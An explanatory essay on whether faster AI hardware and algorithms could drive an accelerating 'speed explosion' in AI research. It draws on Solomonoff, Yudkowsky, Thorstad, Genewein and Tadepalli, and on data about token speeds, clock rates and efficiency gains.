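Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, including artificial researchers, and starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending adds researchers, and the more researchers there are, the faster computing power gets cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733 so that a community that stayed at its starting size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

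If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the original price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The equations then reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. His equations describe an explosion in the number of researchers and have no term for how fast each one thinks, so the explosion can happen even if no machine ever gets faster.

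Yudkowsky's version drew immediate objections on the Extropians mailing list. Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument for the doublings. Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, and complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Leitl was wrong about computer power, which went on growing for decades, but slow memory later became one of the main limits on how fast language models generate text.

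### A delay that does not shrink

Somebody also has to manufacture each new chip. If a doubling in speed needs one year of thought and one year of factory time, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 1.5 years, the third 1.25 and the fourth 1.125. The intervals approach one year but never fall below it, because manufacturing still takes a year.

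Speed then grows exponentially at a steady rate, doubling about once a year. The extra thinking speed has only shortened the doubling time from two years to one.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. If the factory needed only a week, the intervals between doublings would level off at a week, and 52 doublings in a year would multiply speed by more than four quadrillion. Machines would reach the physical limits long before that. So even a short delay rules out infinite growth, but speed could still rise very suddenly. If the delay grew by 10% with each generation of chips, the doublings would eventually come further and further apart.

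Yudkowsky compares such delays to those in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Most appeared almost immediately, but about 0.6% came later, and without them the average would have been only 0.9946. The reaction could grow only as the late neutrons arrived, so it doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

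The time needed to build new sensors and equipment might slow self-improving AI in the same way. It would matter less for software improvements, which an AI company can install without building a factory.

### Using faster chips and running on them

Chip designers have used ever faster computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses two thought experiments to explain why. In one, Intel's engineers receive sealed computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky guesses that they would develop their next generation of chips in perhaps 17 months instead of 18, because they would still think at the same speed.

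In the other, the engineers are programs running on the chips they design, and their robots and sensors speed up with them. If they receive chips from six doublings ahead, all their work goes 64 times as fast, including designing the next chips.

A reader objected that modern chips are too complex to design on old computers, so better computers must already speed up chip design a great deal. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines for only a small part of its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of a new chip technology might be harder. Even if the reader was right, human thinking would still limit the gain.

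The second thought experiment also shows how a stall in chip progress would affect fast researchers. Suppose chips stop improving until somebody has done ten years of work on a breakthrough. Engineers who already think and act 1,000 times as fast as people would finish that work in less than four days.

Yudkowsky calls this scenario unrealistic and uses it only to illustrate strong feedback. Today's AI agents fit part of it, since they run on chips and do some of the research that improves chips and software. But they do not have factories or laboratories that speed up whenever the agents do.

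### The end of rising clock rates

The speed explosion also needs the serial speed of hardware to keep doubling, but this doubling largely ended around 2004. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that Intel's new factories had not raised serial speeds very much since 2004. If clock rates had kept doubling every two years, they would be about 2,000 times as high in 2026 as in 2004. Cerebras's newest wafer runs at 2.8 billion cycles per second, and heat makes much higher rates difficult.

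The number of transistors on the best chips kept growing, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, according to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Because clock rates had stalled, designers used the extra transistors mainly to do more work in parallel. The claim that computer power doubles every two years could therefore stay roughly true while the time needed to run steps in sequence hardly changed.

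By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer thought it very probable that hardware speed would be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion, partly because of the stall. He also expected better algorithms to contribute more than better chips, and thought an AI could grow sooner by spreading onto existing computers than by waiting for new factories.

He still expected some form of very fast thinking to arrive. He thought the first human-designed AI would probably take far more sequential steps than it needed, and that better algorithms could remove the excess. That might bring a "huge gain in effective cognitive speed", either gradually or all at once.

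If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer that needs only 1,000, its developers could make it ten times as fast on the same chip by training it to reason more concisely. They cannot repeat this indefinitely, because once the model writes only the tokens it needs, any further gain has to come from producing each token faster.

Yudkowsky also considers an AI that starts out slower than people even though it uses a large share of the world's computing power. He suspects that even this AI might not give people plenty of time to react, because better algorithms achieve more when they run on more hardware. He compares this to an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. He is unsure how much this would matter for AI.

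### Inventions that happen once

Progress can continue after a one-time gain in speed. Yudkowsky points out that every invention is a one-time gain in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. Progress continued after the steam engine because people invented other things.

Yudkowsky was answering the argument that humans owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to a few thresholds, such as language, that no species can cross twice. On this view, we should not expect a smarter machine to gain a similar lead over humans. He accepts that humans crossed such thresholds but is extremely sceptical that none remain. People still cannot expand their minds onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code, or carry out very long sequences of steps without mistakes.

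This is a good argument against the view that progress will end after one jump in speed. It does not show that progress will accelerate, because new inventions can keep arriving at a steady or falling rate.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference between a one-off gain and a lasting driver with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. For it to grow exponentially, he has to keep reinvesting the interest in more bonds. Similarly, a faster chip produces lasting feedback only if researchers use the time it saves to make further improvements that save more time.

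Feedback can also increase the total gain without making growth continue indefinitely. If the first gain is 1 and each gain leads to another half its size, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. If each gain leads to another nine tenths its size, the total is 10. The total grows without limit only if each gain leads to another at least as large. Progress could therefore speed up considerably for a while and still level off.

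### Level and growth in a simple model

A small model helps to separate the level of technology from its growth. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

d*A*/d*t* = *s* · *A*^(1 − *b*)

*A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how much it rises per year, *s* is research speed, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, research at a constant speed raises technology by the same percentage every year. If *b* is above 0, that percentage falls as technology advances.

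In this model, *A*^*b* is proportional to all the research done so far, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to the current research speed divided by that total. Suppose research begins from almost nothing and becomes ten times as fast in year 10. Researchers have done ten years of work by then, and each later year adds as much work as ten years did before. By year 19 the total is also ten times as large as it was in year 10, and the growth rate is back to its level just before the speedup.

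| Years after the jump | Total research, in years at the old speed | Growth rate compared with no jump | Level compared with no jump, if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 times | the same |
| 1 | 20 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 110 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 1,010 | 1.1 times | 9.2 times |

The growth rate falls back towards what it would have been, but the lead in level remains. That lead approaches tenfold if *b* is 1 and a hundredfold if *b* is 0.5.

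A one-off gain can still be enormous. In the decade after the jump, research makes progress that would otherwise have taken a century, even without any feedback.

If research speed rises with technology, so that *s* = *A*^*g*, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b* − *g*) times as long as the last. If *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so growth slows down. If *g* is also 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *g* is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and an infinite number of doublings would take 3.4 times as long as the first.

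Progress therefore accelerates without limit only if *g* is greater than *b*. The speed explosion assumes that *b* is 0, meaning new doublings never get harder to find, and that *g* is 1, meaning research speeds up as much as the computers do. The stall in clock rates shows how badly the first assumption can fail.

Real technologies have different values of *b*, and the model leaves out factory delays. A minimum time for each doubling would keep growth from accelerating forever even if *g* exceeded *b*.

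### Where the efficiency gains have gone

The standard services of flagship models show little sign of the yearly gains in writing speed we would expect if AI progress were mainly making models faster. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's 47 tokens per second and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 78 were not far from the limit of about 50 that Erdil calculated for early 2024. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

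This comparison is rough because it compares a calculated limit with the speeds of actual services, and it does not go back to 2023. Still, it suggests that the standard output speed of large models changed little in about two and a half years.

Other models are much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking based on Artificial Analysis data from June, puts Inception's Mercury 2 first at 1,075 tokens per second. It lists xAI's Grok 4.3 at 212 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex at 195. GPT-5 Codex is older than GPT-6 Astra but about four times as fast, so a company's newer model can be slower than an older one.

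Customers can also pay for more speed. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at roughly 130 tokens per second, about 2.5 times as fast as the standard service. OpenAI's Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens per second, 15 times Erdil's limit for 2024. Much of that gain came from moving the model to chips with far faster memory. A company can make that move only once, though later chips may bring further gains.

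Standard speeds barely moved, but prices fell sharply. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

Falling token prices overstate the savings because newer models often generate more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) accounts for this by measuring the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and puts overall progress closer to tenfold than a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues report its result as a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year. Some of that fall comes from price competition, so they conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls about fourfold a year.

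At that rate, the cost would have fallen about 32-fold in two and a half years. Almost none of that saving went into raising the standard output speed of the largest models. Part of it went into models that do more work on each question, including longer reasoning, which can make answers slower.

Companies can also use the savings to run more copies, and they have been buying more chips to run them on. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures do not show how companies divided the gains among larger models, longer reasoning and more copies.

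Their choice makes commercial sense because a chip that generates text faster for each user serves fewer users at once. A company might choose differently for its own research, where an earlier result could be worth the extra cost. Public output speeds may therefore understate how fast AI researchers inside these companies can work.

AI has directly helped make AI faster in at least one case. OpenAI's models helped tune the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra, though it is unclear how much of the speed gain came from their work. For this to become a lasting driver, the faster models would have to find further gains of similar size.

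### Growing advantages and slowing growth

Genewein and colleagues include internal processing speed among the advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. With more computing power, an AI can complete more steps in sequence or do more work in parallel. They expect this to be a major advantage over people even with diminishing returns. People also benefit from better computers, but their brains do not get faster.

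They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion.

This is good evidence that the gap between people and machines could keep widening, but weaker evidence of acceleration, because growing tenfold every year is steady exponential growth. After algorithms, the largest contribution comes from spending, which investors cannot multiply by 2.5 every year forever. Genewein and colleagues also say that exponential growth in computing power might bring only linear growth in ability.

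Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that machine intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate for long, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

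Thorstad also argues that any process that nobody can speed up will eventually hold back the rest. New hardware needs mines, power stations and factories, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Even if computing power keeps growing, intelligence may grow much more slowly. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear improvements. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

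A forecast can go badly wrong if it assumes that acceleration will continue. A well-known 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Still, population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, so acceleration can change a great deal before it ends.

Chalmers argues that one reason to expect self-improvement to continue is that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns will stay high after many rounds of improvement.

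In the simple model, harder ideas mean a higher *b*, and weak returns to computing power mean a lower *g*. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect both but does not estimate which is larger for AI research. His evidence also comes mostly from research that people did, so it cannot show how strong the feedback is once AI does much of the work.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to slow growth eventually but do not know when. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The papers still differ on how far AI could go before growth slows. Early measurements may not settle this, because a small difference between the forces that speed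 up research and those that slow it down can decide the long-run outcome.

### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the strength of the feedback from past data. Its model has the same growth law as the simple one above, but people and AI produce research together. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, so progress can sustain its own acceleration only through better software.

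Tadepalli divides that progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the same tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

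For efficiency, the condition is that AI becomes more than twice as efficient each time total research input doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of these growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the condition requires.

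The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take human experts. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1, though it depends on whether METR's tasks resemble real AI research.

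All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, giving an intelligence explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of simulations. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth. Other published estimates of the efficiency ratio include 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models, which fall on opposite sides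 of the threshold.

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could make an explosion look easier than it is. The model may also make an explosion look harder than it is, because AI that chose research directions better than the best people would count only as more efficient, and because AI never takes over every research task in the model.

The model doesn't account for serial speed separately either. It counts ten copies of an AI researcher the same as one copy working ten times as fast, provided the total computing power is the same. A premium service that writes faster but uses more chip time per token would even count as less efficient. The model therefore cannot show how much is gained by finishing a long chain of discoveries sooner.

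Suppose a new method made every AI researcher ten times as fast without using more computing power, but did nothing to make later improvements easier to find. This would not change whether Tadepalli's two conditions hold, because they depend on how strongly each advance contributes to the next. The speedup would make the explosion arrive sooner if the conditions held, and would otherwise bring a burst of progress and a lasting lead.
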